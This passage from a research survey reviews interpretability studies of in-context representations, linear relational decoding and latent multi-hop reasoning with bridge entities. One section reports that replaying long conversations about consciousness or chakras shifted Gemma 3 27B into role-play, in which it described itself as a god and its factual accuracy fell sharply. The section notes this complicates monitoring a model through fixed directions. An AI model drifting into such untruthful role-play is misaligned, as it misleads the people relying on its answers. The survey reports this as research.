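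In Llama-3.1-8B, the energy was lowest shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues conclude that the model first learns the layout and then uses it to make valid predictions. They also considered whether the model might just be repeating neighbours it had already seen. For a 50-word ring and a 25-word grid, they calculated the chance that a word had already appeared once or twice, and neither curve matched the model's accuracy. This rules out only a very simple kind of copying, because a model might need to see a pair of words many times before it copies reliably.

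### A simpler explanation

A drop in energy shows that the vectors have changed, but not that the model uses the new arrangement to choose the next word. Arditi (2026) argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that the arrangement is a by-product of a well-known copying mechanism.

An *induction circuit* has two kinds of attention heads. Previous-token heads add information about each word to the position after it. When "apple" appears again, induction heads attend to positions that received information about "apple" and copy the word there, such as "bird". Every step in the walk goes to a neighbour, so copying an earlier step always gives a valid answer and requires no map of the grid.

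Arditi tested this in Llama-3.1-8B by switching off the heads that behaved most like each kind.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Grid in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 90% | Clear |
| 32 induction heads | about 40% | Clear |
| 32 previous-token heads | about 30% | Disrupted |

Switching off 32 random heads left accuracy at about 85%. The second row shows that the grid can remain after the model has lost much of its ability to do the task, so the grid alone is not enough to produce valid predictions.

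The third row suggests where the grid comes from. The word before "apple" is always one of its neighbours, so the previous-token heads keep mixing the neighbours into the vector for "apple". Averaged over many mentions, the result is roughly

$$\tilde e_i=e_i+\frac{1}{|\mathcal N(i)|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N(i)}e_j$$

where $e_i$ is the word's original vector and $\mathcal N(i)$ is its set of neighbours. Arditi applied this formula once to 16 random vectors, and the plot of the results showed a clear grid.

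The three words on a line show why this works. Suppose their original vectors are unrelated and equally far apart, which gives an energy of 0.67. Mixing turns A into $A+B$, C into $C+B$, and B into $B+\tfrac12(A+C)$. The new vector for B is halfway between the other two, so the three vectors now lie on a straight line and the energy falls to 0.33. The vectors fit the layout perfectly, even though mixing includes no step that infers the layout.

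This formula leaves out the transformation that real attention heads apply to a vector before adding it. It also doesn't explain why the grid takes so long to appear, since the previous-token heads are active from the start. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, give a fuller account, in which mixing repeats at every layer. Repeated mixing quickly removes sharp differences between neighbours but preserves gradual ones, such as those between the left and right sides of the grid. Much of a word's ordinary meaning also fades, because it is unrelated to the word's random place on the grid. A longer text gives the model more mentions to average over, which makes the pattern more stable.

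The gradual differences remain, which is why the energy falls but never reaches zero. Yang and colleagues prove the result for a simplified transformer and assume that its attention follows certain patterns, such as attending to a word's neighbours or to earlier copies of the word. They find that these patterns cover more than 70% of attention connections in real models, but they don't explain how the patterns arise.

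Their account also predicts that models should tolerate occasional errors in the text. When the researchers replaced 1% of the steps with jumps to random words, Llama-3.1-8B eventually stopped predicting invalid steps. However, a model that copied the most frequent next words would also ignore rare errors.

### Does the model use any of it?

Even if the arrangement is a by-product, it could still influence the model's predictions. Park and colleagues tested this by moving the current word to another word's position along the strongest directions, then checking whether the model predicted a neighbour of that other word. On the ring, the model's top prediction was such a neighbour 20% of the time without the change, 61% when they changed the position along two directions, and 77% when they changed it along three. On the grid, the figures were 17%, 57% and 68%.

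Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed three of these directions from Llama-3.1-8B instead. Accuracy on the grid fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, but removing three random directions had no effect. Switching off 32 of the heads involved in copying reduced accuracy to 28%, and removing the three directions as well reduced it to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected from guessing.

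The model therefore uses some of the information in these directions, but it may not use the distances between words. The 16 words differ most along these directions, so changing them could also change which word the later layers treat as the current one. An induction circuit would then look up the wrong word and predict the wrong neighbours.

*Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) argues that Llama-3.1-8B combines copying with a real representation of the layout. The researchers placed the same 16 words on both a grid and a ring, then mixed stretches of walks on each into one text. When each layout supplied half of the text, the vectors showed both layouts, along separate directions. The researchers expected copying alone to produce a single blend, but they did not check this with a simulation like Arditi's.

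They also took two texts that ended in the same word, one from the grid and one from the ring, and replaced the vector at that word in the ring text with the one from the grid text. At layer 30, this almost completely switched the model's preference to the word's neighbours on the grid. The model even favoured neighbours that had never appeared next to the word in the ring text. But the grid text may have contained those pairs, and a vector so close to the output may already contain the prediction. The result could therefore come from the model copying pairs it had seen in the grid text.

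Adding the average difference between grid and ring vectors, a weaker intervention, produced 45% of the full switch, compared with 2% for a random vector of the same length. This is good evidence that the model has a usable signal for which layout it is in. The evidence that longer texts improve the fit is poor, because the team's version of the normalised energy rose from 0.785 to 0.828 on the ring when it should have fallen.

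### Predicting pairs the text never showed

Copying word pairs can't directly explain a correct prediction about a pair that never appeared. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions with Gemma 2 27B in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*. Each of the 16 places on their grid had four words instead of one, and the text showed one of the four at random whenever the walk reached that place. They left certain pairs of words from neighbouring places out of the text. After a long walk, the model still gave these words higher scores than words from places that were not neighbours, though the difference was smaller than for pairs it had seen.

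This suggests that the model had learned something about the places the words stood for. But the four words for each place were similar in meaning, such as four animals or four kinds of food. A model that had seen one animal followed by one food could extend the pattern to other animals and foods without representing the grid.

The same study measured how straight a path the vectors take from one token to the next. If $x_k$ is the vector at token $k$ and $v_k=x_{k+1}-x_k$ is the step to the next token, the bend between two steps is the angle

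$$c_k=\arccos\left(\frac{v_{k+1}\cdot v_k}{\lVert v_{k+1}\rVert\,\lVert v_k\rVert}\right)$$

An angle of zero means the path continues in a straight line. A straighter path could make the next vector easier to predict from the previous ones. On a six-by-six grid with one word per place, paths through the middle layers became straighter as the text grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens. Across the five lengths tested, straightness correlated at 0.99 with the scores of the valid next words.

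The pattern did not hold when the model learned from separate examples, such as countries paired with their capitals. With more examples, the path through the fixed formatting between question and answer became straighter, but the path through the answer did not change, even though the researchers included only correct answers. In a set of riddles, the path through the answer became less straight. Straightening may therefore reflect how predictable the next tokens are more than how well the model has learned the task. Hosseini and colleagues did not test whether straightness helps the model make predictions, which would require intervening on the paths.

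### Using the layout for something else

Lepori and colleagues tested whether models could use the grid to answer new questions, such as which word is two places below "city", as a person who had learned it could. They used three Gemma 3 models, with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The words were arranged on grids or lines of 16 or 25 places. As in the earlier work, the vectors generally came to match the layout as the text grew longer, although in some cases the match later got worse.

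The first experiment changed only where the walk appeared in a chat. In one version, the walk began the model's own reply, and the model had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to reply with the next word. The models reliably predicted a valid word in the first version but struggled in the second. The vectors matched the layout about equally well in both, and longer walks did not help.

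An induction circuit could explain this difference. When the model continues the walk directly, the current token is the last word, so induction heads can look for its earlier mentions. In the other version, markers for the end of the user's message and the start of the reply separate the last word from the model's continuation. The model has to find that word before it can look for what followed it earlier.

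In the second experiment, the model had to combine the layout with a rule. After a walk, the text gave up to ten examples that each paired a word with the word one or two places below it on the grid, or one or two places further along the line. The model then had to apply the same rule to a new word. On the 16-word grid, the models were right about 40% of the time with each rule. For the one-step rule, this is only slightly better than the 33% expected from choosing a random neighbour from the walk. The two-step result is more meaningful, because the right answer never appears next to the word in the walk. The models may therefore be able to use some information about the layout, but most of their answers were wrong.

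In a control, Lepori and colleagues replaced the walk with a list of each word's coordinates. Accuracy was usually much higher, and some models got more than 75% right on the 16-word grid, so the rule itself was not the main problem. Showing the models three complete demonstrations of the task before asking the question did not help, so they probably weren't just failing to notice that the examples were related to the walk.

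The words' vectors also matched the grid less well in the examples than in the walk. Neighbour mixing would produce this difference, because the word before "wing" in an example may be "city", which is two places away on the grid. The previous-token heads then no longer add one of wing's neighbours to its vector.

The model may also have trouble retrieving the layout from the walk. In a box puzzle, an attention head can fetch the word "sock" from a single token. But the grid appears only when researchers average the vectors for each word and compare all the averages, and no single token has to encode that "wing" is two places below "city". Lepori and colleagues call such representations largely *inert* because a researcher can read them but the model can't readily use them for a new task. The unused prior-entity slot in Qwen3-32B is similar.

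Writing out the reasoning helped on lines but much less on grids. Lepori and colleagues ran the second experiment on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using walks of 1,500 words or the same number of neighbouring pairs. Several did much better than the open models on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models were nearly perfect when the text stated the coordinates. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually recognised a grid of the right size, though the researchers did not check whether they placed the words correctly.

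Telling the reasoning models the grid's size improved their results but did not make them perfect. These models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. Reasoning models can also write down a map and read from it, regardless of the geometry of their vectors.

### Facts that change sides in a conversation

Random walks are unlike anything people normally write, but representations can also shift in ordinary conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied how Gemma 3 27B represents whether an answer is factual. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with either "Yes" or "No" already filled in as its answer. They then trained a linear classifier on the vectors at the answer to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. If $\phi(q,a)$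 is the classifier's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, the overall margin is

$$\sum_i\big[\phi(q_i,a_i^{+})-\phi(q_i,a_i^{-})\big]$$

where $a_i^{+}$ is the correct answer and $a_i^{-}$ the incorrect one. A negative margin means that the incorrect answers now look more factual to the classifier.

The margin became negative when the researchers told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it two reversed answers. The classifier had apparently learned to detect the expected answer, which is usually the true one. So the researchers retrained it with opposite-day examples included, so that it had to find a direction that worked in both normal and opposite-day contexts.

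Even this direction failed in longer conversations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in another it discusses chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin became negative for questions related to each conversation but stayed roughly the same for basic science questions. The model's answers changed in a similar way. In the conversation about consciousness, its accuracy fell from 86.4% to 36.4% on related questions and from 99% to 95% on general questions.

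Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play. The model had not written either conversation, but replaying them was enough to change its representations. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the representations switched back and forth as the speaker changed. A science-fiction story about a conscious language model had a much weaker effect. The changes were also smaller in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and minimal in the 4-billion-parameter version.

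The researchers measured these vectors after the answer was already in the text, so the shift may not have caused the model's answers to change. In separate tests, they steered the model before it answered, and the same intervention sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation. This makes it harder to use a fixed direction to monitor or control a model.

Representations of entities can reverse in a similar way. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) uses texts with two facts, such as "Ruby eats the tuna" and "Simon eats the guava", followed by a question about one of the people. The difference between the model's vectors for the two questions points in nearly the same direction when the names change, but in the opposite direction when the order of the facts changes. A researcher who took this direction to mean "Ruby rather than Simon" would identify the wrong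 person in texts that mention Simon first.

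## How does a model get from one entity to the next in a multi-step question?

A model has to retrieve the contents of Box R from the story, the only place they appear, but it learned the capital of Texas in training and stores that fact in its weights. A *two-hop question* such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" requires two learned facts in sequence: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. The question names neither Texas, the *bridge entity*, nor Austin, the answer. A model that works through the question in order has to get from a representation of Dallas to one of Texas, and from there to Austin.

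### Recalling a single fact

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" (the answer is "Apple"). For each model, they used about 1,200 sentences that it completed correctly.

Researchers stopped the last token from attending to certain words over a few neighbouring layers, then measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Blocking the subject's name in the middle and upper layers reduced that probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, such as "is owned by", in earlier layers reduced it by 35% to 45%. The last token therefore takes in information about the relation before information about the subject.

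By that point, the vector at the end of the name contains much more than the name. Geva and colleagues read it with the *logit lens*, which ranks words by applying the model's final word-prediction step to a vector from an earlier layer. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's top words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words for a subject also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it, compared with about 4% for the average of the name's initial vectors in GPT-2.

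The model adds most of these attributes in its early MLP layers, a process called *subject enrichment*. In GPT-2, switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers at the end of the name reduced the share of related words by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention layers.

In the next step, *attribute extraction*, later attention layers bring one attribute to the last token. For 68.2% of the sentences, at least one of GPT-2's attention layers added an update whose top word was the model's eventual answer. That word had ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads did more than copy the most prominent attribute. In 30.2% of these extractions, a head's weights already linked the subject to the answer. The heads still depend on enrichment, because giving them the subject's vector from an early layer cut extractions by up to half.

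"Apple" doesn't appear in the text, so an attention head can't copy it as it could copy the contents of a box. The model has to get it from its weights.

### Relations as linear maps

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked what computation leads from the subject to the answer. Take $s$ as the vector at the end of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and $o$ as the final-layer vector from which the model predicts "trumpet". For some relations $r$, such as which instrument a person plays, a single formula approximates everything the model does in between:

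$$o\approx \beta W_r s+b_r$$

The matrix $W_r$ and the vector $b_r$ stay the same for every musician. Hernandez and colleagues calculated both from eight examples instead of training them to give the right answers. $W_r$ is the average of the Jacobian $\partial o/\partial s$, which measures how small changes in $s$ change $o$, and $b_r$ is the average of $o - W_r s$. The factor $\beta$, 2.25 for GPT-J, corrects for the Jacobian's tendency to underestimate the size of the change in $o$.

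The tests covered 47 relations and used only facts that the model knew. In GPT-J, the formula predicted the same first token as the full model more than 60% of the time for almost half of the relations. The table gives four examples, with ranges across different wordings of the prompt.

| Relation | Formula matches GPT-J | Edit produces the intended answer |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective to superlative | 92–93% | 96–97% |
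| Country to capital | 84–87% | 92–94% |
| Athlete to sport | 78–81% | 90% |
| Person to occupation | 41–46% | 55–58% |

The last column comes from running the formula backwards. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, the researchers took the output vector $o'$ from a prompt about the guitarist Cat Stevens and changed the subject's vector by

$$\Delta s=W_r^{\dagger}(o'-o)$$

where $W_r^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse that ignores the directions in which $W_r$ has little effect. GPT-J then completed "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar". The formula therefore captures directions that the model uses, at least for these relations.

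Linear methods failed for other relations that the model could recall accurately. GPT-J could name the chief executives of dozens of companies, but no linear method the researchers tried matched its answers more than 6% of the time. The relations with the poorest matches tended to have people or companies as answers, and Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible answers to encode linearly at a single layer.

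Linear methods recover more facts when they have more data. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained a linear probe for each relation and tested it on new subjects. At the best layers, the average score was 0.69 for facts about people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films, where 1 would mean the right answer always ranked first. As with any probe, this doesn't show that the model gets its answers the same way. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that the matrix worked nearly as well without $b_r$ for changes of word form in GPT-J and Llama-7b.

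A model transforms an entity's representation most literally when it applies a linear map. The map turns the vector for one entity into a vector for a related entity, and the same map applies to every entity of that kind. A swap between two boxes, by comparison, mostly changes which stored record the model reads.

Even so, the vector at "Miles Davis" does not change, because the result appears at a later token. $W_r$ summarises the combined effect of many layers and is not itself a component of the network. The vector it produces predicts the word "trumpet" but need not contain any other information about trumpets.

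Because the subject's vector stays in place, it can still encode the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the same sentence again. The model almost always repeated the falsehood and ranked the true answer first only 2% of the time. When they applied the relation's linear map to the subject's vector (here, "England"), the true answer ranked first 54% of the time.

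### From one step to two

If both steps in the Dallas question were linear, and the output of the first could serve as the input of the second, the model could chain them:

$$s_{\text{Texas}}\approx W_1 s_{\text{Dallas}}+b_1$$

$$s_{\text{Austin}}\approx W_2 s_{\text{Texas}}+b_2\approx W_2W_1 s_{\text{Dallas}}+(W_2b_1+b_2)$$

But the maps that Hernandez and colleagues found start in a middle layer and end in the last one. By the time the first map has produced "Texas", no layers remain to apply the second. To answer in a single pass, the model has to identify the state early enough for later layers to look up its capital.

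The product $W_2W_1$ is itself a matrix, so a model could learn to map cities directly to state capitals without representing the state. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) describes it as unclear whether models apply the relations one at a time or encode the combined relation, so it looks for the bridge entity (the state, in this example) in the models' activations.

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested each step separately. They wrote 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types and ran them on LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder and the answer is Lula.

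For the first hop, they measured how strongly the model recalls Stevie Wonder at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'". Their *entity recall score* is the logit lens applied to the first token of the bridge entity's name:

$$\mathrm{EntRec}^{\ell}=\log\,\mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x^{\ell})\,W_U\big)_{\text{Stevie}}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the vector at layer $\ell$, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns vectors into scores for words. The score for Stevie Wonder should fall if the prompt mentions "Thriller" instead of "Superstition", or "a plagiarist" instead of "the singer". The second comparison is stricter, because "Superstition" might give Stevie Wonder a high score whatever relation the prompt mentions.

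For the second hop, they compared the model's predictions after the two-hop prompt with those after "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The *consistency score* measures how similar the two sets of probabilities, $p_2$ and $p_1$, are:

$$\mathrm{CnstScore}=-\tfrac12 H(p_2,p_1)-\tfrac12 H(p_1,p_2)$$

The cross-entropy $H$ is larger when the predictions differ more. Yang and colleagues calculated the effect of nudging $x^\ell$ in the direction that increases recall of Stevie Wonder. If the model uses the bridge entity to find the mother, this nudge should make the predictions more consistent. The table shows how often each hypothesis held at the best layer, compared with 50% by chance.

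| Model | First hop, other song | First hop, other relation | Second hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 71% | 63% | 64% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 72% | 64% | 65% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 78% | 76% | 61% |

Larger models recalled the bridge entity more often but were no better at using it. In the 7B model, both effects occurred together in up to 46% of prompts with the first comparison and 38% with the second, compared with 25% by chance. But two unrelated effects that occur in 71% and 64% of prompts would coincide in about 45% of them, so the overlap adds little evidence that the two hops form a chain.

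Results also varied widely around these averages, depending on the type of question. For prompts about the president of the country with a given anthem, the first hop held at least 87% of the time and the second at least 82%, in all three models. With the 70B model, up to 12 of the 52 types gave strong evidence of both hops.

These scores record only the direction of each effect, so a tiny increase counts as much as a large one. They also don't require the model to answer correctly. On the other hand, each test covers only one layer at one token, and Yang and colleagues point out that it could miss a route that spreads over several layers or tokens.

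### The path through Texas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a single question through Claude 3.5 Haiku from start to finish. They approximated the model with a more interpretable one built from *features*, patterns of activity that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. They then drew a graph of how the features influence each other and the answer.

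In the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the word "Dallas" activates features for Texas, and "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital city. Together, these features raise the probability of "Austin", partly through features for saying that word. The graph also contains a direct link from "Dallas" to the features for saying "Austin", which bypasses the Texas features.

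The graph describes an approximation of Claude, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it by intervening in Claude itself. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this change, because Sacramento is the right answer only if the state is California.

The replacement shows that the later steps can get a state from these features, but it doesn't show how much the original answer relied on them. The direct link alone might have been enough to produce "Austin". Suppressing Texas without substituting another state would test that better.

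*ADAG* (2026) comes close to this test in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It automatically sorted the components that contribute to the Dallas answer into clusters, then steered each cluster. Steering most of the minor clusters left the probability of "Austin" at around 95%. Steering a cluster labelled "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%, as if it had completed the first hop and skipped the second. Steering the cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1% and "Atlanta" to 11.8%. Texas clearly affects the answer, but "Austin" was still the most likely one. Its remaining probability could come from a shortcut, or from information about Texas outside that cluster.

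The model represents a bridge entity in nearly all questions of this kind. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used a language model to label the graphs for 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as the bridge and half with a country. The labels included a group of features for the bridge in 97 graphs. People checked the other three by hand and found bridge features in two. The last graph had none. The model may have answered that question directly, or the bridge features may have been among the weaker ones that the graphs leave out.

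### Replacing the bridge entity in newer models

In July 2026, Anthropic published a larger set of replacement experiments on Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The researchers needed a direction in the activations for each possible bridge entity. They averaged a Jacobian over many positions in 1,000 ordinary texts:

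$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

This Jacobian measures how a change to the vector $h$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ affects the final layer at that token and later ones. Hernandez and colleagues calculated a Jacobian for one relation at a time, whereas this one covers whatever the model might write next. Combined with the matrix that turns vectors into words, it gives each word in the vocabulary a direction, which the researchers call a J-lens vector.

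One of their prompts is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" becomes active in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. When the researchers swapped the "spider" and "ant" components of the activations, Sonnet's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop prompts, swapping the bridge entity for a random one of the same kind produced the answer that matched the new entity 54% of the time in Haiku and 70% in both Sonnet and Opus.

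In Sonnet, swapping the bridge entity ("spider") took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer ("8"), which suggests that the model uses the spider before it computes the number of legs. If the "spider" direction worked only because it contained some of the answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The researchers also built vectors for the bridge entity without the J-lens, by averaging the model's activations over other prompts that hinted at the same entity but asked different things about it. Across 90 prompts, J-lens directions could express only 10% to 15% of these vectors' variation. Swapping that part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest of the vector. Because the vectors came from other questions, this is good evidence that the model can use the same bridge representation across different questions.

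A representation that really links the two hops should also work when the second hop changes. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the activations, the model gave China's capital, language and continent when prompted for each. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the study, points out that this edit would have changed at most one answer if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question. Results were less consistent across a wider range of subjects. Of 192 replacements involving countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 succeeded, rising to 101 when the edit was twice as strong. Replacements worked best for countries and worst for numbers, and most failures involved concepts that were only weakly active before the edit.

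The researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each token, sparing those for words the model was about to output. In the strongest version of this experiment, Sonnet's accuracy on two-hop questions fell to almost zero, while its scores on multiple-choice questions and on finding answers in a passage barely changed. The damage was therefore fairly specific, but because so many directions were removed at once, the results don't show which one each question needed.

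In a longer chain, the arithmetic problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 represented 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers of the last token. All three numbers started becoming more active at around the same depth, but they reached the top of the ranking in the order of the calculation. Tang and colleagues did not find this layer-by-layer pattern when the contents of boxes changed.

### Composition or a memorised association

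Texts about Texas often mention both Dallas and Austin, so a model could learn to associate the two cities and answer correctly without combining two facts. A correct answer alone therefore doesn't show that the model combined them. It is stronger evidence when researchers choose questions for which such an association is unlikely.

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) excluded questions whose subject and answer are likely to have appeared together in training, along with questions that a model could easily guess. Of the remaining questions for which the models knew both facts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 8.4% correctly without writing out its reasoning, and GPT-4o answered 7.6%. Their accuracy was 82.6% and 84.5% when the bridge entity was a country, but 6.7% and 5.7% when it was a year.

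The high scores for countries suggest that these models can combine facts. They also mean that many of the questions researchers have traced may be unusually favourable cases, because their bridges are states and countries. A graph with a clear path through Texas is weak evidence that the same model would use a similar path when the bridge is a year. Both models date from 2024, so the percentages may be out of date.

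Intervening on the model's representations can help distinguish the two explanations. If the model composes the facts, suppressing its representation of Texas should weaken the answer "Austin", and replacing that representation with one of another state should lead to that state's capital. If the model relies on an association, it might still represent Texas as a by-product of reading "Dallas", but suppressing that representation should not affect the answer.

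Researchers can also test this by changing a fact in the model's weights. Suppose they edited a model to give Houston as the capital of Texas. A model that composes facts would then answer "Houston" to the Dallas question, while one with a direct association from Dallas to Austin would still answer "Austin". Yang and colleagues cite several studies from 2023 in which edits to one fact failed to carry over to facts that depend on it. The models may have memorised the dependent facts separately, or the edits may have changed only how the models complete a particular kind of sentence.

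A direct map from cities to state capitals, like the product $W_2W_1$, would be harder to detect than a memorised pair. It could give the right answer for a city that never appeared alongside its state capital in training, so testing only on such cities would not rule it out. But its output would not change if researchers replaced Texas with California partway through the computation. The replacement experiments are therefore the best evidence that models sometimes use the bridge entity. Some of the support for "Austin" remains when researchers disrupt Texas, which suggests that this may not be the only method models use.

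## Why do models that know both facts fail to combine them?

A language model may correctly complete "The performer of Imagine is" with "John Lennon" and "The spouse of John Lennon is" with "Yoko Ono", yet fail on "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The *two-hop gap* is the share of such failures among questions for which the model knows both facts:

$$\text{gap}=P(\text{combined answer wrong}\mid\text{both single answers right})$$

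The size of the gap depends on what counts as knowing a fact, because a model might answer correctly under one wording but not another. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested small open models on questions about historical dates and counted a fact as known only if the model got it right under several wordings. This stricter test excluded 15% to 44% of the cases that had passed with one correct answer per fact, but it lowered the failure rate by only 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points. Unreliable knowledge therefore explains only a small part of the gap.

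### The size of the gap in 2026

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) built questions from facts in Wikidata, a public database, and turned off the models' written reasoning. They kept a question only if the model could answer each of its parts separately. To make memorised associations less likely, they also discarded questions in which Wikidata directly links two entities that should be connected only through an intermediate step.

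Models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families answered 37% to 64% of the two-hop questions correctly, a gap of 36% to 63%. When a question required four or more facts, they were right at most 12% of the time.

The same models did far better when the prompt stated the facts. Detkov and colleagues gave every entity an invented name and mixed in 16 irrelevant chains of facts. The models answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of three-hop questions correctly. They can therefore combine two facts without writing out intermediate steps, but often fail when they have to recall those facts from their weights. Longer chains remained difficult even with the facts in the prompt, with accuracy of 4% to 29% on questions that required six facts.

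Older models had a large gap too. The counts in *Layer-Order Inversion* show that GPT-J failed 56% of the two-hop questions whose facts it knew, and Llama 3 8B failed 41%. On four-hop questions, they failed 81% and 59%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed more than 90% of the filtered questions in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*

These studies used different questions, so their results don't show whether the gap has narrowed. Detkov and colleagues also tested only open models, and the best closed models of late 2026 may have a smaller gap.

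### A bridge entity that arrives too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Hopping Too Late* that models often identify the bridge entity, but too late to use it. Geva and colleagues found that GPT-2 and GPT-J add most of their information about an entity in their early layers. To answer the question about Imagine, a model must first identify the performer as John Lennon. By then, the computation may have passed the layers that could have supplied his spouse's name.

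Biran and colleagues tested six models from the LLaMA and Pythia families. They removed questions that a model could answer from only part of the text, for example if it completed "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono". They then compared questions the model got right with ones it got wrong despite knowing both facts.

The researchers looked for the bridge entity with a method called Patchscopes. They took the vector at the end of "Imagine" and inserted it into a different prompt, which lists a few names with short descriptions and ends with a placeholder. If the model continues by describing John Lennon, the vector encodes him. They used the same method at the last token of the question to look for the final answer. The table shows the average layer at which the bridge entity and the final answer first became readable.

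| Model | Layers in model | Bridge entity, right answers | Bridge entity, wrong answers | Final answer, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

The final answer appeared after the bridge entity in all six models, as expected if the models take the steps in order. The evidence that failures come from a late bridge entity is weaker. The bridge entity appeared later in failures than in successes in four of the models, but by more than two layers only in the two LLaMA 3 models. Patchscopes found the bridge entity in only 41% to 78% of the failures, so the averages leave out the rest.

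A second experiment, *back-patching*, tests the explanation more directly. Biran and colleagues copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same token and reran the model from there. If the vector already encodes John Lennon, the model can now process that information with layers that had already run. In up to 66% of the failures, at least one copy produced the right answer.

This suggests the models often had the information they needed, but in the wrong layer. However, the 66% includes every question that at least one choice of layers fixed. A 32-layer model has almost 500 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, so some of the successes may be luck. In at least a third of the failures, no copy helped.

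*Layer-Order Inversion* used Patchscopes on longer questions and found that models don't always work through the steps in order. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity was still readable before the final answer. On four-hop questions, the final answer was readable in Llama 3 8B at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. The wording of a question may make some answers likely before the model has identified the bridge entities. Disturbing these early signals at the end of the question had strong effects in GPT-J but much weaker ones in Llama 3 8B, so Llama 3 8B, the better model, seems to rely on them less.

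*Layer-Order Inversion* and *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) both link many failures to the extraction of the final answer. In the failures that *Layer-Order Inversion* examined, the right answer was often no more prominent than the bridge entities, even in the last layers. This could happen because the bridge entity appears late, or because later layers can't use it regardless of when it appears.

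### Upper layers that never learned the second fact

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated why the later layers might be unable to use the bridge entity. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. Each fact consisted of an entity, a relation and a second entity, all represented by arbitrary tokens, so the model could not guess answers from general knowledge.

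The model was trained on every fact individually and on 273,600 two-hop questions built from 95% of the facts, the *practised* facts. The other 5% never appeared in a two-hop question during training. The researchers tested the model on four kinds of new combination, labelled II, IO, OI and OO, where I is a practised fact and O is one of the other 5%.

| Test | First fact | Second fact | Accuracy |
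|---|---|---|---|
| II | Practised | Practised | 100% |
| OI | Seen only on its own | Practised | More than 80% |
| IO | Practised | Seen only on its own | Almost 0% |
| OO | Seen only on its own | Seen only on its own | Almost 0% |

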